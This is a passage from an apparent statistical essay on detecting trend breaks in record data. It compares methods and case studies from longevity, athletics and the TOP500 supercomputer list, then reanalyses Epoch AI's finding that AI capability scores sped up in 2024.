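But a large r includes values that the theory no longer describes, while a small one leaves few observations, as Shin, Park and Park (2026) explain in *Automated selection of r for stationary and nonstationary models*. They test increasing values of r until the next observation no longer fits the distribution implied by the larger ones. For 50 years of heavy rainfall in Sancheong, South Korea, their test gave an r of 7, as did a test based on gaps. A test based on entropy gave 6, and an older one gave 20, the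 largest r they allowed.

When the location has a trend, the model assumes that all r best scores follow it. Shin and colleagues call this a strong assumption that may hold only for small r. In AI it would fail if one developer pulled ahead while the next four stayed on the old trend. Including their scores would then hide the change the analyst was looking for, so it helps to compare results for r = 1, 3 and 5.

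### Published tests for a break

Kojadinovic and Naveau test whether a series of maxima all come from the same distribution. They split the series at each possible date, estimate the location on both sides, and calculate

T = max over k of k(n − k)/n^(3/2) × |estimate from first k − estimate from the rest|

They do the same for the scale and the shape. After dividing T by an estimate of its variability, they get a p-value from the Kolmogorov distribution. Running three tests raises the risk of a false alarm, so they suggest the cautious rule of reporting a change only if at least one p-value is below a third of the chosen threshold.

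The tests don't require the maxima to follow the generalised extreme value distribution exactly. In simulations with 50 to 400 maxima, the false alarm rate stayed near 5% unless the upper tail was very heavy. But a general rank-based test had more power to detect changes in location. Both approaches need far more data than is available for AI. Kojadinovic and Naveau left at least 10 maxima on each side of a split, which is impossible with 15 quarterly maxima.

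The null hypothesis rules out steady improvement, as it does in the record tests. An analyst could subtract a fitted trend first, but would then have to simulate new thresholds.

Other researchers build the break into the model. *A change-point model for the r-largest order statistics* (2020) allows one break in the distribution of the r best values and also estimates r. The paper applies the model to river levels and to daily returns on the NASDAQ stock index. *A Bayesian model for multiple change point to extremes* (Nascimento and Silva, 2017) allows more than one break. The closest match for AI is probably *Regression models for change point data in extremes* (Nascimento and Assunção, 2021), because a regression can include both a trend and the number of releases.

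### Choosing between the methods

A quantile, an order-m frontier or an extreme-value model is the better choice when the main concern is a growing number of serious attempts. If most of the growth is in small systems, those three need a carefully chosen population, and a top-N rule is simpler. The envelope is hard to recommend for AI data except as a drawing aid. The table uses the earlier example with Gumbel scatter and a σ of 5, and shows the eventual change in height relative to the trend when the release rate doubles.

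| Method | Data needed | Twice as many similar systems | As many small systems again | One score far too high | How to test a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Record scores and dates of all serious releases | +3.5 points | 0 | Blocks new records until the trend catches up | Simulation, or Castillo-Mateo's test adjusted for a steady trend |
| Top N | All scores near the frontier | +3.5 | 0 | Adds one wrong point among many | Simulation with the same top-N rule |
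| 90% quantile | All scores, from a stable mix of systems | 0 | −3.8 | Hardly any effect | Quantile break search with simulated thresholds |
| Envelope | Accurate scores at the upper edge | +3.5 | 0 (area version) | Can determine the whole line | Simulation; BIC for envelopes as a rough guide |
| Order-m (m = 10) | All scores, from a stable mix, with enough in each period | 0 | −3.8 | Moves by roughly m/n of the error | Kink in the period values, with bootstrap or simulation |
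| Extreme value | The r best scores of each period and the number of serious releases | 0 if the model includes the number of releases | −3.5 if the analyst counts the small systems | Little effect on location, more on σ | Likelihood with and without a kink, with a simulated threshold |

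## What became of breaks found in longevity, athletics and supercomputing records

Researchers outside AI have been fitting trends to record data for decades, long enough for their findings to be tested with later data or a different selection rule. One of the best-known disputes is over whether human lifespan has reached its limit.

### The oldest person to die each year

Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122, the highest documented human age. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, argued that the maximum stopped rising at about that time. They used data on 534 supercentenarians, people who lived to at least 110, who died in France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1968 to 2006. They kept only the highest age at death from each year.

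On their chart, the maximum levelled off around 1995, so they split the data there and fitted a line to each part. Before the split, the maximum rose by 0.15 years per year. Afterwards it fell by 0.28 years per year, but this decline was not statistically significant (P = 0.27). They concluded that human lifespan has a natural limit, and put the chance of a death above age 125 in any given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

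The published correlations and p-values imply that the second line was fitted to only 12 yearly maxima, compared with 21 for the first. They also imply a 95% interval of −0.80 to +0.25 for the second slope, which includes the first slope of 0.15. The two slopes differ by only 1.8 standard errors, even before correcting for the choice of split date by looking at the chart.

The later maxima averaged 114.9 years, only about 0.3 years below the first line extended to the middle of the later period. The case for a break therefore depends on the slope within those 12 years, and much of that slope is due to Calment. She died in the third of those years, at an age about six years above the fitted line. If the 1997 maximum had been in line with the others, the slope would have been about −0.1 instead of −0.28.

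Dong and colleagues acknowledged that so few deaths could produce a pattern like this by chance. As a check, they plotted the second- to fifth-highest ages of each year and saw the same plateau. A second database, which runs to 2015, gave a rise of 0.12 before 1995 and a fall of 0.14 afterwards. These checks add less support than they seem to, because the next-highest ages come from the same years and countries, and the second database must include many of the same people.

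Neither check accounts for the number of attempts, here the number of people who reach 110. Dong and colleagues found that the average age at death among supercentenarians had not increased since 1968, even while the maximum was rising. They took this as support for a limit, but growth in the number of people reaching 110 would produce the same pattern. If half of the survivors die each year after 110, each doubling of the number who reach that age raises the expected yearly maximum by one year and leaves the average age at death unchanged. Growth of 11% a year in that number would then produce the whole slope before 1995.

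The same assumption can also produce the plateau. The database contains about 14 deaths a year. If that number stayed constant, the model's highest age at death each year would average 114.7 years, close to the observed 114.9, even though the model has no age limit.

Newman and Easteal's (2017) objections in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan* included changing sample sizes, as well as rounding errors and a mishandled logarithm in the regressions. They also found that the limit had been rising over time. Hughes and Hekimi replied that the data were compatible with several future trends. *Limits to lifespan growth* reproduces their three possible trajectories, one of which plateaus later.

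### Every death above a high age

Analysts can use every death above a high age, rather than only yearly maxima, to estimate how the risk of dying changes with age. If the risk levels off, no age is impossible to reach, though very few people will live to the most extreme ages. A fixed limit on lifespan requires the risk to keep rising until survival becomes impossible.

*Human life is unlimited* (Rootzén and Zholud, 2017) found no sign that the risk of death increases after 110. Later studies started at 105, which gave them far more data. *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes a French dataset with 9,612 semi-supercentenarians, who lived to at least 105, but only 241 supercentenarians, who lived to at least 110. Earlier work on Italian data had found that death rates level off, or nearly do, after 105. *Regularities in human mortality after age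 105* found no rapid increase in risk in any population it covered, though for most countries it lacked data on people born after about 1910.

A Dutch study concluded the opposite, that lifespan has a finite limit for both men and women. Belzile and colleagues objected that the risk of death still rises between 100 and 105, which could hide a plateau at higher ages and make the extrapolation invalid. The choice of which deaths to count therefore affects this method too, but through the starting age rather than the date of a break.

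Dong and colleagues stood by their result. Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018) replied to Rootzén and Zholud in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, citing other extreme-value studies that had found a limit. They also proposed distinguishing a "limit", where the chance of survival is exactly zero, from an "effective limit", where it falls below some threshold.

That distinction removes much of the disagreement, but it also weakens the original claim. If 14 people a year reach 110 and half the survivors die each year, someone will live past 125 about once in 2,300 years. This is a limit for most practical purposes, and it requires neither a biological maximum nor a break in 1995.

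Calment's record has stood since 1997, as *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* notes. This long wait is weak evidence for a limit, because even if 100 people a year reached 110, there would be about an even chance that nobody would live past 122 over a 29-year period.

### The highest national life expectancy

A related dispute concerns average life expectancy rather than individual lifespans. In 2002 Oeppen and Vaupel took the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year from 1840 to 2000 and found that one straight line fitted the whole series. Many people used that line to predict further gains at the same pace.

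Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, extended the period to 1750–2005 and excluded data they considered doubtful. They found several segments with different slopes and linked each to a major advance in health.

Two exclusions show how the inclusion rule could change the result. Norway's figures for 1840 to 1860 came from incomplete death registration. Missing deaths inflate life expectancy, making a country more likely to hold the record. New Zealand's figures covered only its non-Maori population, a small group that included many immigrants who were healthier and richer than most people. This group had the world's highest life expectancy in most years from 1876 to 1940.

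When an analyst removes a leading country from the longevity record, the second-best country takes its place, and the record falls only in the years the removed country led. Removing Norway lowers the start of the series, and removing New Zealand lowers a long stretch in the middle. The data after 1940 hardly change, so the line connecting the early and late years has to bend. The doubtful estimate for AlphaGo Zero had a similar effect on the training-compute series.

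The exclusions do not explain all of the difference. *Highest Life Expectancies*, a later paper by Vallin and Meslé, describes the record as stagnating until near the end of the 18th century, then rising with the first successes against famine until the 1880s. The first of those changes came before Oeppen and Vaupel's series began, so only the later bends can contradict their straight line, and those depend more on which countries are included.

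Vallin and Meslé expected progress to slow because further gains have to come from people at older and older ages. They allowed that a new medical breakthrough could start another segment in the trend. A straight line fitted to past records can't show which will happen, even if it fits well.

### Years without a sports record

*Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* discusses the limits of both longevity and athletic performance. Athletics has better data in one respect, because athletes compete every season and each year's best result is available even if nobody breaks the record.

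In October 1968 Bob Beamon jumped 8.90 metres and improved the men's long jump world record by 55 centimetres. Nobody beat that until Mike Powell jumped 8.95 metres in August 1991, so the record series shows one huge improvement followed by almost 23 years without change.

| Year | Best jump of the year | World record at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 8.35 m | 8.35 m |
| 1968 | 8.90 m | 8.90 m |
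| 1972 | 8.34 m | 8.90 m |
| 1980 | 8.54 m | 8.90 m |
| 1983 | 8.79 m | 8.90 m |
| 1987 | 8.86 m | 8.90 m |
| 1991 | 8.95 m | 8.95 m |

By 1972 the best long jump of the year was back at the level of the record that Beamon broke in 1968. The yearly best then improved by about 3 centimetres a year until 1991, while the record improved by only 0.2 centimetres a year between Beamon's jump and Powell's. A break search on the records would find a sudden rise in 1968, followed by a halt. The yearly bests show that Beamon's jump was an outlier and that much of the later improvement came in the early 1980s.

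A yearly series can also reveal a decline, as in the earlier 1,500 metres example, but it still has some of the weaknesses of records. Yearly bests improve when more athletes compete, and one athlete can affect several years in a row. Carl Lewis had the longest jump of the year in 1981, 1982 and 1983, so those three results are hardly independent. Using the ten best athletes of each year, with one result per athlete, reduces the influence of any one athlete but not the effect of more athletes competing.

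### Three series from one list of supercomputers

Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. Analysts can compare three series from the same data: the speed of the No. 1 machine, which is in effect a running maximum; the speed of the No. 500 machine, which is the threshold for a top-500 rule; and the combined speed of every machine on the list.

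Growth slowed first at the bottom of the TOP500 list of supercomputers. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) reports that the No. 500 machine's performance grew 1.91x a year until 2008 and 1.55x a year after that. Growth in the average of all 500 machines, which follows the same path as the total, slowed only in 2013. For the No. 1 machine, the paper gives a single fitted growth rate of 1.89x a year from 1993 to 2014.

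The break in 2008 has much stronger support than the one in longevity. The list has many years of data on each side, and Strohmaier and colleagues traced the slowdown to the number of processor sockets. In new systems without special processors, performance per socket grew steadily by 1.45x a year, while the number of sockets grew by 1.29x a year until 2008 and 1.07x afterwards. Multiplying the rates gives 1.87x before the break and 1.55x after it, close to the growth of the No. 500 machine in each period.

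The cause is less certain than the date. People first blamed the recession, but growth didn't recover when the economy did. In 2019 Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling, which had let chipmakers raise clock speeds without using more power. According to The Next Platform (2019), he thought commercial buyers at the bottom of the list reacted at once because they were the most sensitive to price. National laboratories saved up for an extra year or two and bought larger machines, which kept the total on its old trend until 2013.

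This account explains the five-year delay, but it fits the per-socket figures only indirectly. Performance per socket had not slowed, because extra cores had made up for the stalled clock speeds. The end of Dennard scaling must therefore have had its effect mainly by changing how many processors people bought.

The break in the No. 1 series was the hardest to pin to a date because the series depends on one machine at a time. Even in 2019, The Next Platform described its flattening as harder to discern. The slowdown is now obvious. The top machine of 2015 reached 33.9 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). At the old rate, the top machine in November 2026 would have reached roughly 50 exaflops (50,000 petaflops). China's LineShine, the current No. 1, reaches 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500 (2026).

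The table's November 2026 figures for the total and the entry level come from 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. The starting figures come from the November 2020 list, when Japan's Fugaku was No. 1 and TOP500 (2020) already described a flattening growth curve.

| Series | Growth before the slowdown | When it slowed | Growth from 2020 to 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 500 | 1.91x a year | 2008 | 1.14x a year | 2.86 petaflops |
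| Total of all 500 | 1.91x | 2013 | 1.42x | 19.57 exaflops |
| No. 1 | 1.89x | No clear date | 1.31x | 2.198 exaflops |

The total now mostly reflects a handful of national projects at the top of the list, so it is a poor measure of the typical supercomputer. Going by the performance figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the ten fastest machines supplied just over half of the total in June 2026. LineShine alone accounted for almost 60% of the increase since the previous list.

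Growth at No. 500 has slowed a second time, from 1.55x a year to 1.14x, but this slowdown is harder to interpret than the first. Up to 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines were new on each list, compared with 45 in November 2025 and 27 in November 2026, the fewest ever. Companies have also been putting much of their new hardware into AI data centres, many of which never appear on the list. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* cautions that the ranking is far from covering the whole market. A change in who submits results therefore probably explains part of the recent slowdown.

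### How far the comparison with AI goes

The TOP500 has ranked 500 systems on the same benchmark since 1993, so its 2008 break can't come from a new citation threshold or a revised index, as a break in AI data could. But both kinds of data depend on what owners choose to disclose. LineShine first appeared on the list at No. 1, and an undisclosed training run could similarly have already passed the known compute record.

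The supercomputer data also suggest caution when two AI series disagree. In Epoch AI's 2024 comparison, training compute slowed among the top 10 models but not clearly among notable models. The top and bottom of the TOP500 showed a similar disagreement in 2012, except that the slowdown was at the bottom. That disagreement was largely a matter of timing, because the rest of the list slowed later.

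AI analysts should not have to wait as long as demographers to find out. If half of the survivors die each year after 110, the maximum age before 1995 rose by about 0.1σ a year. In the earlier example for AI capabilities, the trend rises by 2σ a year. Relative to the scatter, the AI trend therefore rises as much in one year as the longevity trend did in about 19. But the population of AI systems also changes much faster. The spread of ECI scores has already narrowed, so analysts who wait for more data must also check that the new systems are comparable with the old ones.

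## Checking a published break: the 2024 acceleration in AI capability scores

Epoch AI's analyses in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026 all found that AI progress sped up in 2024. Their estimates of how much it sped up differ, largely because of GPT-4's long lead in 2023. Epoch AI publishes its scores, so anyone can repeat the fits with other choices. Any recalculated slopes, forecasts or probabilities in the text are the author's own calculations from those scores.

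### Three analyses of the same speed-up

In the December 2025 analysis, the line through the 17 records bends on 8 April 2024, when its slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the first slope and 13 to 18 for the second, which allows a speed-up of 1.3x to 3.1x. These intervals are only a rough guide because they come from bootstrapping the frontier, and the bootstrap is unreliable for maxima.

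One of the 17 records appears to have the wrong date. The December table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points on 24 May 2024. In the September 2026 table, the May version of that model scores 127.2 and the version released four months later scores 132.7. If the December score belongs to the later version, Gemini 1.5 Pro never held the record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes its place. Recalculating with this change puts the kink at about 11 May, with slopes of 8.2 before it and 16.2 after it. The BIC gain grows from 3.4 to 4.8, which slightly strengthens Epoch AI's case.

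The April 2026 report prepared the data in four ways, to see whether the answer depended on how the frontier was drawn.

| Preparation | Data points | Effect on GPT-4's year in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Record on release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | A gap between two points |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Can include models that fell short of GPT-4 |
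| Daily maximum | Best score so far, repeated every day | 352 days at the same height |
| Daily interpolation | Daily values on straight lines between records | 352 days rising by 0.3 points in total |

Epoch AI added interpolation so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. It makes little difference to the 2023 plateau because Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by so little. The main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data. But three of the four use the same record-setting models, and none uses every system, so we can learn little from their agreement about the effect of selection.

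The report's eight curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one kink, and five smooth curves that steepen over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, the first forecast used only data up to June 2024.

Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on these three measures, but several of the smooth curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for faster progress was stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

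The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions. Another possible explanation is that the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to find a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

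The September 2026 update extended the two separate lines to June 2026. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year and is based on 10 records, while the reasoning line rises 14 points a year and is based on 13. Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, with seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two lines therefore overlap in time by more than five months.

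### GPT-4's year in the lead

Only five models from GPT-4 onwards held the overall record before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

| Model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 |

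A line through all five scores from before reasoning models rises by 2.3 points a year, a sixth of the later pace. Leaving out GPT-4 alone raises the slope to 11.5 points a year, four-fifths of the later pace.

Starting the series earlier doesn't settle the question. The September data begin with Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out less than three weeks before GPT-4 and scored 109.7. Including it raises the slope from 2.3 to 9.3. Epoch AI left it out because it considered GPT-4 the first true frontier model in the dataset. That is reasonable, since GPT-3.5, which is in the extended December data, came out a year before LLaMA-65B and scored about ten points higher. But leaving out LLaMA-65B makes the series open with an exceptionally strong model.

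Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year is higher than 2.3 because its non-reasoning series continues after September 2024, with five more models from Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.7 to GPT-4.5 at 137.6. Each was the best non-reasoning model at its release, but none held the overall record, because o1-mini had already reached 136.6 and o1 reached 142.7 in December. Their scores rose at about the same pace as in spring 2024. The figure of 6 is therefore an average of a nearly flat year and a year of growth at around 11 points.

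Dropping GPT-4 is a crude check because it also discards most of 2023. It is better to remove the model and work out which others would have held the record. Without the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the June 2023 version sets the record with a score of 121.9. The table compares several choices, with all slopes recalculated. The slope for reasoning models is 14.2 in every case.

| Treatment of GPT-4 | Overall records before September 2024 | Non-reasoning records to February 2025 |
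|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| March 2023 version removed, later version leads | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| All three versions before Claude 3 Opus removed, Claude 2 leads | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Series starts at Claude 3 Opus | 11.5 | 10.8 |

The slope for reasoning models is higher in every row, but the speed-up on Epoch AI's own definition shrinks from 2.2x to 1.3x. The second row is probably the fairest test of measurement error. The two versions of GPT-4 came out three months apart and differ by 4.3 points, and the interval for the March version runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The third row leaves out a real achievement by OpenAI, so it shows how much the result depends on one model family, but it isn't a better estimate of progress.

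The evidence for a jump in level depends less on GPT-4 than the evidence for a change in slope does. For the 17 overall records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, a single straight line has a BIC of 15.8. Adding a jump of 3.7 points in September 2024 lowers the BIC to 9.3, even with the date counted as an estimated parameter. Letting the slope change as well raises it to 11.7. Records from 2024 onwards therefore favour a step up with the first reasoning models, and the case for a faster pace depends on the data from 2023.

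### Could steady progress have produced the same records?

GPT-4 might have been a lucky early draw from a steady trend, followed by a wait while everyone else caught up. The linear drift model gives the chance of a wait that long. Suppose the trend rises by b points a year and the scatter is Gumbel with scale σ. The chance that the record rises by no more than d points in T years is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ)·(e^(bT/σ) − 1))

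Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, the record rose by an average of 11.2 points a year. In the first 18 months, up to the day before o1-mini was released, it rose by 3.8 points. If progress was steady, the chance of a stretch this slow is about 0.2% when σ is 2 points, 1.3% when it is 3 and 7% when it is 5. If GPT-4's true score was the June version's score, the chances rise to 0.5%, 3% and 11%.

These figures favour a real change but overstate the evidence for it. They apply to a stretch chosen in advance, whereas this one drew attention because it was slow. They also depend heavily on σ. The average step between records suggests a σ near 2, which makes the steady trend look implausible, but this estimate assumes that each release is an independent draw.

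The two large steps of late 2024 are less surprising than they look. The 17 steps between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 2.1 points. With Gumbel scatter, step sizes are roughly exponential, and the largest of 17 would average 7.3 points. The actual largest, o1-mini's, was 6.6 points. The second largest, o1's, came directly after it. If the steps came in random order, the two largest would be adjacent about one time in eight.

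Growth in the number of releases can't explain much of the break. The dataset gained 50 systems in 2023 and 62 in 2024, enough to lift the record by about 0.2σ, or at most a point. The earlier test on the timing of records showed no sign of a change after adjusting for steady drift, though it had little statistical power.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper by Ho and colleagues behind the ECI, includes tests on artificial data with a known speed-up, which help show whether a method can detect a real change. Estimating the false-alarm rate for Epoch AI's 17 records would require the simulation test described earlier, which Epoch AI's three analyses don't report.

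### Looking just below the record

The fifth-best release of each half-year depends much less on one outstanding model.

| Half-year | Best new release | Fifth-best new release |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 126.2 | 109.7 |
| Late 2023 | 121.1 | 118.0 |
| Early 2024 | 130.0 | 126.5 |
| Late 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 |
| Early 2025 | 147.5 | 144.6 |
| Late 2025 | 155.1 | 150.3 |
| Early 2026 | 162.5 | 157.7 |

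The fifth-best score rose by 8.5 points from late 2023 to early 2024, and by an average of 7.8 points per half-year after that. Over the whole period it rose 16 points a year, with no visible acceleration in 2024 or at any other point.

The followers' steady pace doesn't refute an acceleration either. In early 2023 the fifth-best model was more than 16 points behind GPT-4, and its developer could gain ground by copying methods OpenAI had already shown to work. By mid-2024 the followers had caught up, and after that they could rise only as fast as the leaders did. Fast catch-up before 2024 followed by a faster frontier would produce a nearly straight line. The same steady pace would be expected under either account, so the series is mostly useful for showing how unusual GPT-4's position was.

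### Forecasts from the December fit

New records are a better test because nobody had seen them when Epoch AI fitted its lines. The table extends the December 2025 kinked line and the rejected straight line to later dates. It also includes a second straight line, fitted only to the December records from Claude 3 Opus onwards.

| New record | Date | Score | Kinked line | Straight line from 2021 | Straight line from Claude 3 Opus |
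|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 153.2 | 158.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.9 | 154.0 | 159.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.9 | 155.5 | 161.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 156.9 | 163.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 166 | 166.6 | 159.5 | 167.2 |

The kinked line was never off by more than 1.5 points. The long straight line, which ignores the acceleration and continues the old average pace, was 3 points too low in February and more than 6 points too low by September. Some of the gain in 2026 may come from that year's rise in releases, but probably no more than 2 points.

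But the line from Claude 3 Opus did almost as well without a kink. The new records confirm that the frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year since early 2024. Establishing a break also requires the earlier slope, which can't be estimated from the new records.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Astra's score, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives its release date. Epoch AI's September trend gives 165.3 for that date, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra scored less than a point above 165.3. Lee also reports a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, which is above Claude Fable 5's June score and in line with the trend.

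These comparisons are accurate only to about one point, because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly and new results can move old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol has a score of 161.1 in the September table and 162 in Lee's analysis. If Astra's score contains a similar shift, it was almost exactly on trend. The choice of benchmarks matters more. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so an index with more coding benchmarks could have had a different record holder.

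*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the latest leaders. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). The September trend projects a record of about 168 on that date, with an interval from 164 to 174, so a score of 163 would be meaningfully below the projection, while 170 would not be evidence of a new acceleration. The projection needs refitting before that comparison, because Epoch AI has switched to a Bayesian model for calculating the index. The new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

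### METR's time horizons

METR's data seem to offer independent support. In December 2025 Epoch AI ran its break search on them and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, compared with 90% in April 2024 for the ECI. METR times people on the same tasks it gives to the models, so its scale has a concrete meaning and doesn't shift with each new benchmark.

Selection happens earlier, though, when METR chooses which models to test. Testing a model on long tasks takes a lot of work, and most of the 33 models in the table Epoch AI used were leading systems or close to them. Fifteen of the 33 set a record, compared with 17 of 149 in the ECI. An analyst can't compare METR's records with the whole field because METR never measured most of it, which also makes it harder to judge how many attempts each record had to beat.

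GPT-4 is less of an outlier on this measure. Its horizon was 5.4 minutes, and GPT-4 Turbo beat it with 8.6 minutes in November 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes by June 2024, so the horizon grew 2.7x a year from GPT-4. It then grew 5.3x a year, from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. This supports a faster pace after mid-2024, because the slower growth before then wasn't caused by a single model going unbeaten.

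The later rate is much less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes. Ending the series with Claude Opus 4.5 raises the growth rate from 5.3x a year to 8.5x. The interval for its horizon runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so the difference between 5.3x and 8.5x is well within the error of that one measurement.

The problem has grown since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their paper's title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Noisier top scores push a record series upwards, so an acceleration that appears only in the latest time horizons is more suspect than the 2024 one.

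The ECI and METR results show accelerations of roughly the same size. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and 6 points a year means one about every ten months. METR's records doubled every eight to nine months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every five months between o1-preview and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. However, both measures draw on many of the same models, so a few developers' release decisions could have shaped both results.

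### OpenAI's break and Anthropic's

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, argued in November 2026 that the 2024 break was really OpenAI's. OpenAI sped up, overtook the others and then dominated the frontier, so its own trend and the overall trend became nearly the same. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. They had a break of their own in late 2025, also of about 2x, and have since moved to the front.

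The September scores bear out the first part. The table gives recalculated slopes, in points a year, through each group's own records.

| Models included | Before September 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | 10.7 | 12.4 to September 2025, then 18.5 from November 2025 |
| Everyone except OpenAI | 10 | 15.3 |

OpenAI's early slope is so low because its series also starts with GPT-4. OpenAI set 13 of the 19 overall records in the data and Anthropic set three, so the frontier series mostly reflects one company's models. The change after September 2024 was biggest at OpenAI, but everyone else's records also sped up, rising about one and a half times as fast as before.

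Anthropic's second break is less certain. Its slope of 18.5 is estimated from five models, and the last, Claude Fable 5, scored nearly 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 days earlier. Without Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 becomes Anthropic's new record in July 2026 and the slope falls to 15.9. That is a speed-up of about 1.3x over the previous year, which a handful of records can easily produce by chance.

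With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline begins around the time of the 2024 break, so the estimate concerns a possible second acceleration at one company and is not evidence for or against the first. Internal data avoid the problem of unreleased models, and a single developer's series doesn't change when a rival enters or leaves. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't refit the trend or check how much it depends on the latest models.

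The explanation is also in dispute. Many people attribute Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI systems helping with the research, and METR thought this probably accounted for most of it. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the same gain that OpenAI got from training reasoning models in 2024, a year later. If so, it would be a one-off change that moves from company to company, whereas a feedback loop in AI research would keep steepening the trend. Both explanations fit the slopes measured before and after the break, so telling them apart will take evidence about how developers trained their models, or several more years of scores.

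### Models that the public can't use

A public record series dates a capability from the day a model is released and tested, which can be long after the company first has it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and that partners were already using it to find software vulnerabilities before any public release. The September ECI table has no entry for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's best listed model from April is Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.9.

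Anthropic tracks its models with an internal version of the index, on which Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the straight line through eight earlier models. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Most of the evidence for an acceleration at that point therefore came from a model that outsiders couldn't test. The size of the acceleration also depended on where Anthropic split the data, with the ratio of the new slope to the old ranging from 1.86 to 4.3, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method.

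A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it lowers the record but doesn't change its slope. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year and every company waits three months, the record is always 3.5 points lower than it would be without the delay. The slope changes only while the delay is changing. The record flattens when companies start to wait longer, and it jumps when they release the models they have held back. An analyst could therefore date a slowdown and then an acceleration even if progress inside the laboratories had been steady.

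Partial releases complicate this further. Claude Mythos 5 was never released publicly, so independent testers could evaluate only its restricted counterpart, Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards could refuse a question or pass it to the older Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it. Evaluators had to choose between scoring the model people can use and scoring the underlying model. A record series that mixes the two can shift in level when the safeguards change.

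In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two pauses that would affect the series differently. The company stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That hides progress without necessarily slowing it, and six months of hidden progress at the current pace would amount to about 7 points. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If that delay carried through to the finished model, Anthropic's capabilities would be about 1.6 points behind its earlier schedule.

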